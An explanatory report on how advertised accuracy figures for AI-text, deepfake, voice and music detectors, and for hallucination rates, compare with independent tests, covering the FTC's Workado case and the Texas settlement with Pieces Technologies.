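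Workado had not built or trained the model behind its detector. Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Sivesind and Winje, made it for a bachelor's thesis and published it for anyone to use. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reports that they trained it on 20,000 examples from a collection of research abstracts. According to the FTC, ChatGPT generated half of those examples. The model was 98.2 percent accurate on other abstracts of the same kind, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.3 percent of the human-written ones as AI-generated.

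The students had also published detectors trained on Wikipedia articles and on a mixture of articles and abstracts. Workado advertised training on Wikipedia but used the only type of model in the project that was not trained on it.

The students who developed the academic model also tested it on other writing and posted the results online. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI text. The FTC alleges that Workado relied solely on the academic result. Workado had not tested the detector on marketing copy, or on text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training.

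The test did not fit the claim, though relying on someone else's test was not necessarily a problem. A result for abstracts written by ChatGPT is weak evidence of how well a detector works on sales copy written by Claude, and the developers' own figures for non-academic text contradicted the ad.

Workado settled without admitting or denying these allegations, so the FTC never had to prove them (FTC, *Decision and Order*). Under the order, Workado needs evidence for any future claims about its detectors and had to write to its customers. CyberScoop quotes the draft letter: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." EPIC (2025), a privacy group, asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but the terms the FTC listed when it approved the final order do not include it.

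### What the 53 percent figure measures

The FTC has described the 53 percent figure in two ways. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a detection rate, the share of non-academic, AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. In a press release, the FTC called it the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content", which would also cover human writing. In the same release, Chris Mufarrige, director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

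A coin toss would flag half of AI texts and half of human texts, so a detector that catches 53 percent of AI texts is no better than a coin only if it also flags about half of human texts. The complaint gives no false-positive rate, but its other figures allow an estimate.

Suppose the 53.2 percent and 74.5 percent figures come from the same test, with 100 AI texts and 100 human texts. The model would have correctly identified about 53 of the AI texts. To classify 149 texts correctly overall, it must also have identified about 96 of the human texts and wrongly flagged about four. Flipping a coin for each text would classify about 100 correctly and wrongly flag about 50 human texts.

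The test may not have been evenly split. If $b$ is the share of AI texts in it, the false-positive rate $F$ is

$$F = 1-\frac{0.745-0.532\,b}{1-b}$$

This rate falls as $b$ rises, and it stays below 25.5 percent for any mix of human and AI texts. If both figures come from one test, the model did better than a coin toss. But they may come from different tests, since the complaint calls 74.5 percent the developers' "best result" and the lower figure could belong to another run. In that case the calculation is invalid, and the false-positive rate can't be determined from the complaint.

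The FTC made a narrower comparison in the complaint itself, saying the detector would do barely better than a coin toss for someone who only wanted to know whether AI-generated marketing copy would be detected. The relevant measure for that customer is the detection rate, because every text submitted is AI-generated.

Workado's claim fails on either reading, since 74.5 percent is far below 98, but the distinction matters to people accused on the basis of a detector's result. The complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating, yet its figures mainly show that the model failed to flag machine-written text. In the evenly split example, about 93 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 67 percent of the clean results, so customers would have had more reason to distrust a clean result than a flag.

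### False positives in recent tests

Early AI text detectors deserved their poor reputation. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023 and concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable" (quoted in Indicator's article on Pangram). *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram's own benchmark, reported a false-positive rate of 9.24 percent for its competitor Originality.ai. A company's test of its rivals is weak evidence, but at that rate, most flagged texts would be human-written if few of the texts checked were AI-generated.

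Research detectors also improved. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which several teams caught over 99 percent of the machine text in RAID, a large benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

The leading commercial tools now do much better than that. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. With a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.ai about two passages and GPTZero about 14. An open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model, flagged 95 percent of these unfamiliar passages. Workado's model, which started from the same kind of network, made the opposite error on unfamiliar text and missed about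 half of the machine writing.

Jabarian and Imas also report error rates at the best threshold for each genre, which they chose using the same passages. For Pangram, that threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A school could not tune thresholds this way without its own labeled texts, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide for buyers. Very short passages were harder to classify. Among Amazon reviews of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent and GPTZero 3.0 percent.

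Other tests have used different kinds of writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined essays submitted to an American master's program in public policy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used published abstracts, and *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used the RAID benchmark. The table shows the false-positive rates from these three tests and four others. A dash means the test did not report a rate for that detector.

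| Test | Human writing | What counted as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | Score of 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.71% | 0.11% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 benchmark texts | Detector's own verdict | 0 | 0 | – |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Score of 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | – |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 well-known writers | Default verdict | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
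| Isley and colleagues | Pre-ChatGPT application essays, counted by applicant | "AI" label; for GPTZero, also "high" confidence | 0.3% | 0.8% | – |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts from 2009–18 | Any label except fully human | 0.02% | – | – |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages from a control period | Detector's own verdict | 0.01% | – | – |

A detector that makes no errors on $n$ independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95 percent confidence. For 1,992 passages, that is 0.15 percent, or about one in 660. According to *America Has a Pangram Problem*, the company says its detector wrongly flags about one text in 10,000. Even with no errors, a test would need roughly 30,000 human texts to support that figure. The two false flags among 20,100 web pages match it almost exactly, although a true rate as high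 as one in 3,200 is also consistent with that result. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 of those pages, or about 8 percent.

The number of writers can matter more than the number of passages, because errors may cluster in the work of someone whose style triggers the detector. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors. Even if a detector falsely flags none of them, as many as 3 percent of similar authors could be at risk. The authors were established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. None of the samples in the table consists of school essays, which are what teachers check.

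The admissions study comes closest to that use. Each applicant submitted about five essays and counted as wrongly flagged if any one of them was, so these rates are higher than the rates per essay. They also count only the detectors' highest-confidence results as flags. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and lower-confidence results as AI use, its false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

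Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed essay prompts, headers and formatting marks left over from file conversion. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Many of the essays dated from after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could not know which label was right. Still, a school that uploads whole files could get different results from those in the study.

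Nakajima and Mizuno note in their review that earlier research found detectors flagged non-native English speakers more often. Isley and colleagues found no such gap for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test. That is encouraging, but applicants to a selective graduate program have to write English well, so the result may not hold for a teenager still learning the language.

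Originality.ai's results show why a false-positive rate should come with a version number and a description of the text tested. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of the detector's 19 false flags were on fiction, and it wrongly flagged nearly 10 percent of the fiction passages. Jabarian and Imas, using another threshold, found that it flagged about 0.25 percent of excerpts from old novels. The two tests can't show how much of the difference came from the software and how much from the books. The company advertises a rate of under 1 percent for its academic model in *What Is Originality.ai’s Academic Model for Students and Teachers?* Epoch AI's single false flag among 165 scientific passages would fit that claim, but Epoch AI tested a different model.

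### Misses and disagreements

Indicator reports that Pangram advertises "99.98% accuracy". Nakajima and Mizuno found that it correctly cleared the same share of human abstracts, 4,999 out of 5,000. But it also labeled 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, along with 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. On an even mix of human abstracts and GPT-5 rewrites, its accuracy would be about 97 percent. With Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, it would be about 60 percent, below the 74.5 percent the FTC cited against Workado.

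This comparison is hard on Pangram because Muse-Glimmer was the worst case of 23, rewriting an existing abstract differs from generating one from scratch, and the company retired the tested version in September 2026. Even so, a buyer who takes "99.98% accuracy" to mean that the tool will catch nearly all AI text could be badly wrong. Detectors also miss more text when people deliberately disguise its origin.

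Two good detectors can disagree about the same article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. An accused writer could therefore often get a different answer from a second detector. The comparison cannot show which tool was right, because nobody knew who had written the articles.

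Running several tools and treating any flag as proof increases a writer's risk of being falsely accused. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 of their own detectors this way, each set to a 1 percent false-positive rate, and the combination flagged 11.9 percent of human-written abstracts. Agreement among several detectors is better evidence than one flag out of many, but tools trained on similar examples may make the same mistake.

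### When AI has edited a person's writing

For many writers, the dispute is over how much AI helped them. Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts without giving it the rest of the article. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 percent of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent, respectively.

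The researchers present these edits as a stand-in for assistance that guidelines allow, and argue that using the detectors punishes honest writers. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the instructions asked for at least some changes and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. The detectors may therefore have correctly flagged the wording, but they could not show whether the ideas belonged to the person or whether the editing broke a rule. The same score could point to a violation at a university that bans AI rewriting and to acceptable work at one that permits it.

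The study also found that Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of unedited abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero 8.9 percent. These are not confirmed errors, because researchers may have used AI to write the abstracts. Pangram's rate was 2.1 percent in chemistry and 26.6 percent in theology. Theological style alone seems unlikely to explain the higher rate, since neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or recent writing may have changed in a way the detectors mistake for AI, but the study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

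### Acting on a flag

Some institutions now reject work after AI screening. NeurIPS, an AI conference, used Pangram on submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The organizers rejected 178 papers (18.4 percent of the total) without review and requested evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123. They said they had first run several analyses to rule out significant numbers of false positives.

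The percentages imply about 967 submissions. If people had written all of them, a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about one paper per ten such conferences. At a rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag nearly ten papers at each conference. Both figures are far below the 178 rejections, so AI had probably written or rewritten most of the rejected papers. For authors who wrote their own argument and had AI polish the text, the outcome depends on the conference's policy.

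Public accusations are harder to check. People have cited Pangram as evidence that AI wrote prizewinning fiction, relationship columns in the *New York Times* and the Pope's tweets, according to Indicator. Detectors can be tested only on texts whose origin is known, and in most of these disputes nobody outside the writer's circle can establish whether AI wrote the text.

Giving up detectors would not end false accusations, because readers form their own suspicions. Isley and colleagues showed admissions officers a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. GPTZero had classified as human about a third of the essays that the officers judged more likely to be AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. The program had not used a detector in admissions, so an officer's unrecorded guess could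 hurt an applicant's chances.

Sellers argue that critics are judging them by older products. Pangram complains in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* that leading universities and the public saw reliable detection as impossible or even "snake oil", and it cites Jabarian and Imas's results. Its chief executive, Max Spero, says in *America Has a Pangram Problem* that calling a text AI-generated carries "a huge weight" and that the company does so only because it is extremely confident. Jabarian is more guarded about the industry. He says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that detection works, but that sellers' websites claim 99 percent success and a buyer cannot check this without running a benchmark like his.

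At least one critic has partly changed his mind. Requarth published a correction in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* after arguing with Pangram's chief executive online, rereading the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists. He now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by major models, even in short passages. He still thinks companies play down failures in everyday use, and advises readers to take their published error rates "with a grain of salt".

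## Deepfake and synthetic-media detectors: advertised accuracy and results in use

Detectors for images, video and audio are less accurate on material unlike their training examples, which is also the main weakness of text detectors. In addition, a photograph or recording has often passed through several apps that resized and compressed it before anyone checks it, and compression removes much of the fine detail that detectors use. The best commercial tools do well in some independent tests, but the same product can detect four fakes in five in one test and fewer than one in three in another.

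### Recognizing a fake and finding a watermark

Some tools marketed as AI detectors are trained classifiers, like those for text, that analyze the content itself. An image classifier may examine fine texture, the relations between neighboring pixels and the mix of visual frequencies. A high score means the file resembles the AI-made examples in the training data, as genuine photographs sometimes do. A low score means the classifier found no such resemblance, which can happen with an AI-made file if the generator is newer than the training data.

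A watermark detector looks for a signal that the generating software hid in the file. Google's SynthID puts an imperceptible signal into images, audio, text and video that Google's AI tools generate or edit. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, calls a detected watermark a very strong indicator that AI made or changed the content. The watermark does not show how much AI changed. If the detector finds no watermark, the file may still come from another company's generator. In July 2026, Google's chatbot Gemini recognized only the watermarks of Google's own tools, and anyone checking a ChatGPT image had to use a separate OpenAI website.

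Content Credentials, a related system, attach a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file. A valid record shows what the signer recorded about the file, but a missing record proves little. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out that watermarks and signed records are both voluntary, and that an enormous amount of unmarked content is already circulating.

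A watermark, when present, can settle a dispute quickly. In July 2026 a picture spread online that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. The fact-checking site Snopes debunked it after finding a SynthID watermark that had survived repeated screenshots (Сизов, 2026, *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*). Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that a watermark also showed that OpenAI's tools had generated a picture of the British home secretary in a keffiyeh.

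A watermark detector, unlike a classifier, can catch only fakes that carry a watermark, so its accuracy figure has to be read differently. If a tool finds 99 percent of the watermarks it looks for, but only 40 percent of the fakes a newsroom receives carry one, it will catch about 40 percent of the newsroom's fakes. An ad for "99 percent detection" would be true only of marked files.

### What sellers advertise

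In May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of five commercial image classifiers. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) compares each tool's results with the claims on its seller's website. The table lists those claims and the support for them quoted in the audit.

| Seller | Claim | Stated support |
|---|---|---|
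| AI or Not | "98.9% AI Detection Accuracy" | The company's own evaluation on a recent public academic dataset |
| ScamAI | "Industry-leading accuracy"; generally "95.3% detection accuracy" | None quoted |
| Sightengine | "highest accuracy for AI-generated media detection" | A study by the University of Rochester and the University of Kansas |
| Hive | Outperforms competing models and human experts | An independent research study from 2024 |
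| ZeroGPT | No accuracy figure for its image detector | – |

None of the quoted claims includes a false-positive rate or the threshold used to produce the accuracy figure. AI or Not does describe the kind of data it used, but not which generators made the fakes or how many genuine images the detector wrongly flagged. ScamAI adds that accuracy varies by media type and attack technique, but this caveat is too general to be very informative.

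Hive and Sightengine both cite outside research, so their advertising claims are establishment claims under US law, and each company needs a study that shows what it claims. The age of Hive's study is a problem because a customer in 2026 would probably take the ad to describe the current products, while a 2024 study could show only that the detector beat its rivals on the generators of that time.

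For the audit, Blachez and colleagues took 15 photographs of the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and satellite imagery, and counted a score of 50 percent or more as a flag. ScamAI wrongly flagged six of the 15. If it wrongly flagged only 5 percent of such photographs, and its errors were independent, it would flag six or more of 15 less than once in 10,000 tests. The result still does not strictly contradict the advertised 95.3 percent, because "detection accuracy" could mean the share of AI images that the tool catches.

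### Commercial detectors in independent tests

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first large tests of commercial detectors on circulating material. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service, in 2024. The best commercial model was right on 78 percent of the videos, 89 percent of the audio and 82 percent of the images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some recordings they could not otherwise classify. They tested 22 commercial models, but their contracts required them not to name the seller behind any score, so buyers could not use the results to check a particular company's advertising.

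Later studies name the products. In *Fit for Purpose?* (September 2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial tools on 232 political images from social media. About 200 of the images were fake, so labeling every image fake would have been 86 percent accurate. Only four of the nine tools did better, and four others scored below 65 percent. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim more than 98 or 99 percent accuracy, but do not say whether those companies made the weakest tools.

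Video was harder, and all three video tools were less accurate than simply calling every clip fake, which would have been right 82 percent of the time. Hive missed about two-thirds of the 141 fake videos. (The paper's text describes these errors as genuine videos flagged as fake, but its totals add up only if the errors were missed fakes.) AI or Not caught 83 percent of the fakes, but the same totals imply that it wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos.

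In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial detection services on 100 images chosen for their difficulty, including face swaps, stills from AI video and phone photographs with small AI edits. Most of the images were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. Neural Defend did best, catching 99 percent of the 78 fakes on which it gave a verdict and wrongly flagging three of the 21 genuine images. TruthScan flagged no genuine images but caught only 35 percent of the fakes.

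Four other products appear in at least two of the three tests that name sellers. The counts of wrongly flagged images for the study by Lin and colleagues are calculated from the accuracy and miss rates it reports.

| Tool | Lin and colleagues: fakes caught; genuine flagged | Deshmukh and colleagues: fakes caught; genuine flagged | Blachez and colleagues: heavy AI edits caught; genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
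| Reality Defender | 94%; 4 of 32 | 84%; 2 of 21 | – |
| AI or Not | 88%; 1 of 32 | – | 15 of 15; 1 of 15 |
| Hive | 82%; 1 of 32 | 30%; 0 of 21 | 9 or 11 of 15; 0 of 15 |
| Sightengine | – | 25%; 0 of 21 | 5 of 15; 0 of 15 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's result on heavy edits both as nine images and as 73 percent, which would be 11.)

Hive wrongly flagged one of 68 genuine images across the three tests, and Sightengine none of 36. These samples are small, and a tool that makes no errors on 36 genuine images could still wrongly flag about 8 percent of them in wider use. But the results suggest that both companies set their tools to avoid false accusations, even if that means missing many fakes. Either company could truthfully advertise a low false-positive rate on these images. A claim of "98 percent accurate" would be much harder to defend, because Hive caught from 30 to 82 percent of the fakes,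 depending on who chose the images.

Part of the problem is the threshold. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, Hive scored a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine image about 90 percent of the time. A threshold below the 0.5 they used would therefore have caught more fakes, though probably with some false alarms. However, Lin and colleagues observe that ordinary users seldom have the labeled images needed to adjust a threshold, and that a threshold chosen for this year's fakes may not suit next year's.

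### New generators and compressed files

B-Free, a research detector, can perform much worse outside the laboratory. Its accuracy was about 99 percent in a test with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator, but only 72 percent with images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, according to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026). On pictures that had circulated online, many of them with false claims about the news, it caught 36 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine photographs.

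The last two figures come from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine ones. The researchers included a fake only when a disclosure, an original photograph or a published investigation established that AI had been used. All ten specialized image classifiers they tested did worse on this set than on eight earlier benchmarks. The researchers' own classifier fell from an average of 95 percent balanced accuracy to 61 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine images cleared, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

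Small edits are one reason these images are hard to detect. In a case the researchers took from Dazhong News, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. Almost all of the remaining image was genuine, so there was little for a classifier that scores the whole image to detect.

General-purpose AI models did better than the specialized classifiers. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the genuine photographs. But these models can also use background knowledge and the material around a picture, which may not help an insurer checking a photograph of a dented car. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire in question. On 126 fakes that came with text or other context,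 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62 percent when it was given the whole file and 34 percent when it was given only the picture.

Retraining a detector on newer fakes restores much of its performance but can increase false alarms. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing research detectors on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50 percent on an even mix of real and generated images because they called nearly everything genuine. One detector, AIDE, caught 0.1 percent of the fakes. After the researchers retrained it on a small sample from the same 26 generators, it caught 88 percent, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.7 to 14 percent. A company that updates its detector for new generators therefore cannot assume the old false-positive rate still holds.

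Ordinary file handling also affects detection. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG lowers the performance of trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. Compression can lead detectors to flag genuine images as well as miss synthetic ones. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, 66 of them genuine, and the misclassified images were significantly more compressed than the rest.

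Lin and colleagues found that further compression and blurring made little difference to most of the research detectors they tested, which seems to contradict this. They attribute the result to platforms having compressed the political images before anyone collected them. If so, compression had already contributed to the low scores, and a seller who tests on clean files will not see that effect.

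### Voice detectors

Voice detectors have similar trouble with new generators. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent voice-generation and voice-conversion systems. They report each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29 percent, and five of the eight had rates of about 47 percent or higher.

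In *VoxENES 2026*, MP3 compression raised the best detector's error rate from 27 to 48 percent, which made the detector almost useless. Adding white noise, oddly, lowered the error rate to 17 percent. The researchers suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently, but they altered only the synthetic recordings, so the noise may have made the fakes easier to identify. The MP3 test likewise compared compressed fakes with uncompressed genuine speech, whereas a bank's telephone line would alter both. The paper also covers only published research models, so it does not show how well commercial voice detectors work.

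Background music also makes fake voices harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues found that it raised the share of fakes missed by about 26 percentage points, even after they had retrained the detectors on similar recordings. Creators of deepfakes often add music, so a seller's test on clean speech would leave out a common case.

### Genuine images flagged as fake

When a detector flags a genuine photograph, it has either made an error or correctly detected a minor AI edit. To distinguish these cases, Blachez and colleagues tested each of their 15 war photographs as published and again after asking an AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background.

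The five tools gave ten apparent false alarms in 75 checks of the published photographs. The photographs came from credible publishers, and nobody has shown that AI altered them. The chief executives of ZeroGPT and AI or Not blamed poor image quality, and ZeroGPT's chief executive added that pictures from war zones often have blur and unusual lighting that can mislead a detector. Many people would use such a tool to check news photographs.

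Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27 percent of the lightly edited versions, and ScamAI flagged 93 percent. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said the tool is meant to flag any AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. A flag that is correct under one company's definition of a fake can therefore be an error under another's, so an accuracy figure means little unless the seller states its definition.

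After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumors of his death, people on X shared a result from Hive's detector that rated the clip 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated. They took it as proof that he had been killed. Other images from the café confirmed that the video was authentic. NewsGuard thinks a filter or light edit blurred the background and caused the result. If AI did the blurring, the detector was right to pick up AI editing, but viewers would still have been wrong to conclude from the score that the video was fake.

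Watermark detectors have produced disputed results too. In July 2026 Schenk uploaded genuine and AI-made files to Gemini in different orders and asked whether each had a SynthID watermark. Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in the chat, so it wrongly reported a watermark in a genuine photograph that followed an AI image. The fault was probably in how the chatbot passed on the results, and Google fixed it within days of the report.

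According to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October 2026, by which time it was receiving a million verification requests a day. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

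Full Fact sensibly calls the images "apparently real", because a politician's denial doesn't rule out that a staff member used an AI tool to brighten the picture or remove a passerby. An update by Google wouldn't settle the question either, since the company might be correcting a faulty detector or changing how it reports small edits. The five cases are therefore weaker evidence of error than the mix-up in Gemini, which Schenk reproduced with files he had made himself. But even a very rare error would matter at Google's scale. If most of the million daily requests concerned unmarked files, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce nearly 100 wrong results a day.

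### Musicians and music detectors

AI-music detectors have certainly flagged some human-made songs by mistake. Boisvert, relying on reporting by Digital Music News, names SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud as tools that have done so. The flagged songs include electronic tracks from the 1980s, decades before any AI system could have generated them. Detectors also react to drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals, which musicians used long before generative AI. But the error rate can't be calculated from a list of flagged songs, because nobody has counted how many similar songs the tools cleared.

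A recent song is harder to judge because the musician may have used AI for one instrument, for mastering or for nothing at all, and a flag does not show which. Testers therefore prefer older recordings as their genuine examples. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), for instance, includes 8,672 human-made tracks uploaded before 2010, so any flag on them counts as an error.

For *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026), researchers adjusted five detectors until none flagged any of 5,000 tracks from before the current generators, then counted a song as AI-made only if all five agreed. This standard is stricter than that of a distributor that questions an artist over a single flag. It protects musicians but will miss some AI songs. *IncrementDET* (2026) used a looser standard. With a false-positive target of 1 percent, it detected 90.8 percent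 of tracks from the twelve generators it was prepared for. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a distributor that received 10,000 human-made songs a week would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The paper advises platforms to calibrate the detector on their own catalogs and to seek further evidence before acting against a musician.

People can also evade these tools with simple changes. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) found that existing detectors lose much of their accuracy when someone alters a song's speed. The paper's own detector is robust to speed changes but only partly robust to pitch changes. A seller's accuracy figure for unaltered files would therefore overstate how many songs the tool catches from people trying to collect royalties fraudulently.

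A yes-or-no label cannot accurately describe a song that mixes human and AI parts. The detector in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) is meant to classify vocals and accompaniment separately, but its developers report a significant number of false positives and say artists should be able to challenge its results. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* recommends telling musicians and listeners which kinds of AI involvement a detector flags. Without that information, a singer who recorded her own voice over an AI backing track cannot tell whether a flag on her song is a mistake.

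## Hallucination rates and hallucination detectors

Some companies claim that their product rarely hallucinates, and others claim that their tool catches hallucinations in text a model has already written. To support the first claim, a company has to count the errors in its product's output. The second requires a detection rate and a false-positive rate, as claims about deepfake detectors do. In both cases, someone must first decide which statements are false, and experts can disagree about that even when they have all the relevant documents.

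### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a program summarizes a patient's record in 20 statements, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one error is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The seller could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 1 percent per statement. A hospital that measured the rate per summary would find 18 percent, or about 39 percent if each summary had 50 statements.

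Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25 percent for early models to 1.2 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At 6.6 percent per citation, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing a hallucinated one.

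A seller can also lower the rate by counting fewer kinds of error. Liu and colleagues left out real cases cited for claims they do not support, and therefore call their figures a lower bound. A company that reports only "severe" hallucinations in medical summaries would count a dose ten times the right amount but ignore a wrong admission date.

The result of a hallucination test also depends on what the tester compares the output with. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that conflicts with the material given to the model from text that conflicts with the facts. If a hospital record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the record but false about the patient. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should examine each important legal claim together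 with the authority cited for it, because a cited authority may be real but overruled or from the wrong jurisdiction.

### The Texas case against Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in a press release. The attorney general alleged that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

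Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It paid no fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Rangel (2024) explains in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the settlement was an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a set of promises that the parties filed in a state court in late August. Among other things, Pieces promised to disclose more about its accuracy figures.

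The company also objected to the state's account of the settlement. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it says that the assurance never mentions the safety of its products and that no evidence shows any risk to the public. It says the dispute was only about how it reported hallucination rates on its own severity scale, which took several years to build, and that no industry-wide scale exists for hallucinations in summaries of hospital patients' records.

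The state's announcement does not explain how investigators reached their view. It includes no error count or description of any software test, and it does not identify what was wrong with the company's figures. "Likely inaccurate" could mean that investigators found more severe errors than Pieces had advertised, thought its testing was too limited, or disagreed with what it called severe. In the terms of US advertising law, the claim might have been false or merely unsupported. The case shows that a state will challenge such a figure, but it is weak evidence of how often the software made mistakes.

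The advertised rate, as the state quoted it, also lacks a unit, so the 100,000 could be summaries or individual statements within them. Pieces had recently announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A rate just under 1 in 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 summaries with a severe error. If the company counted statements, and each summary had 20 of them, the same rate would mean about 1,080 statements with a severe error. Supporting even the per-summary claim would require checking roughly 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

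Pieces had a fair reason to invent its own scale, because there was no industry standard. But a doctor who reads "severe hallucination" will probably think of any error that could harm a patient, however the company defines the term. Without the company's definition, a hospital could not tell whether the figure covered the mistakes it cared about.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

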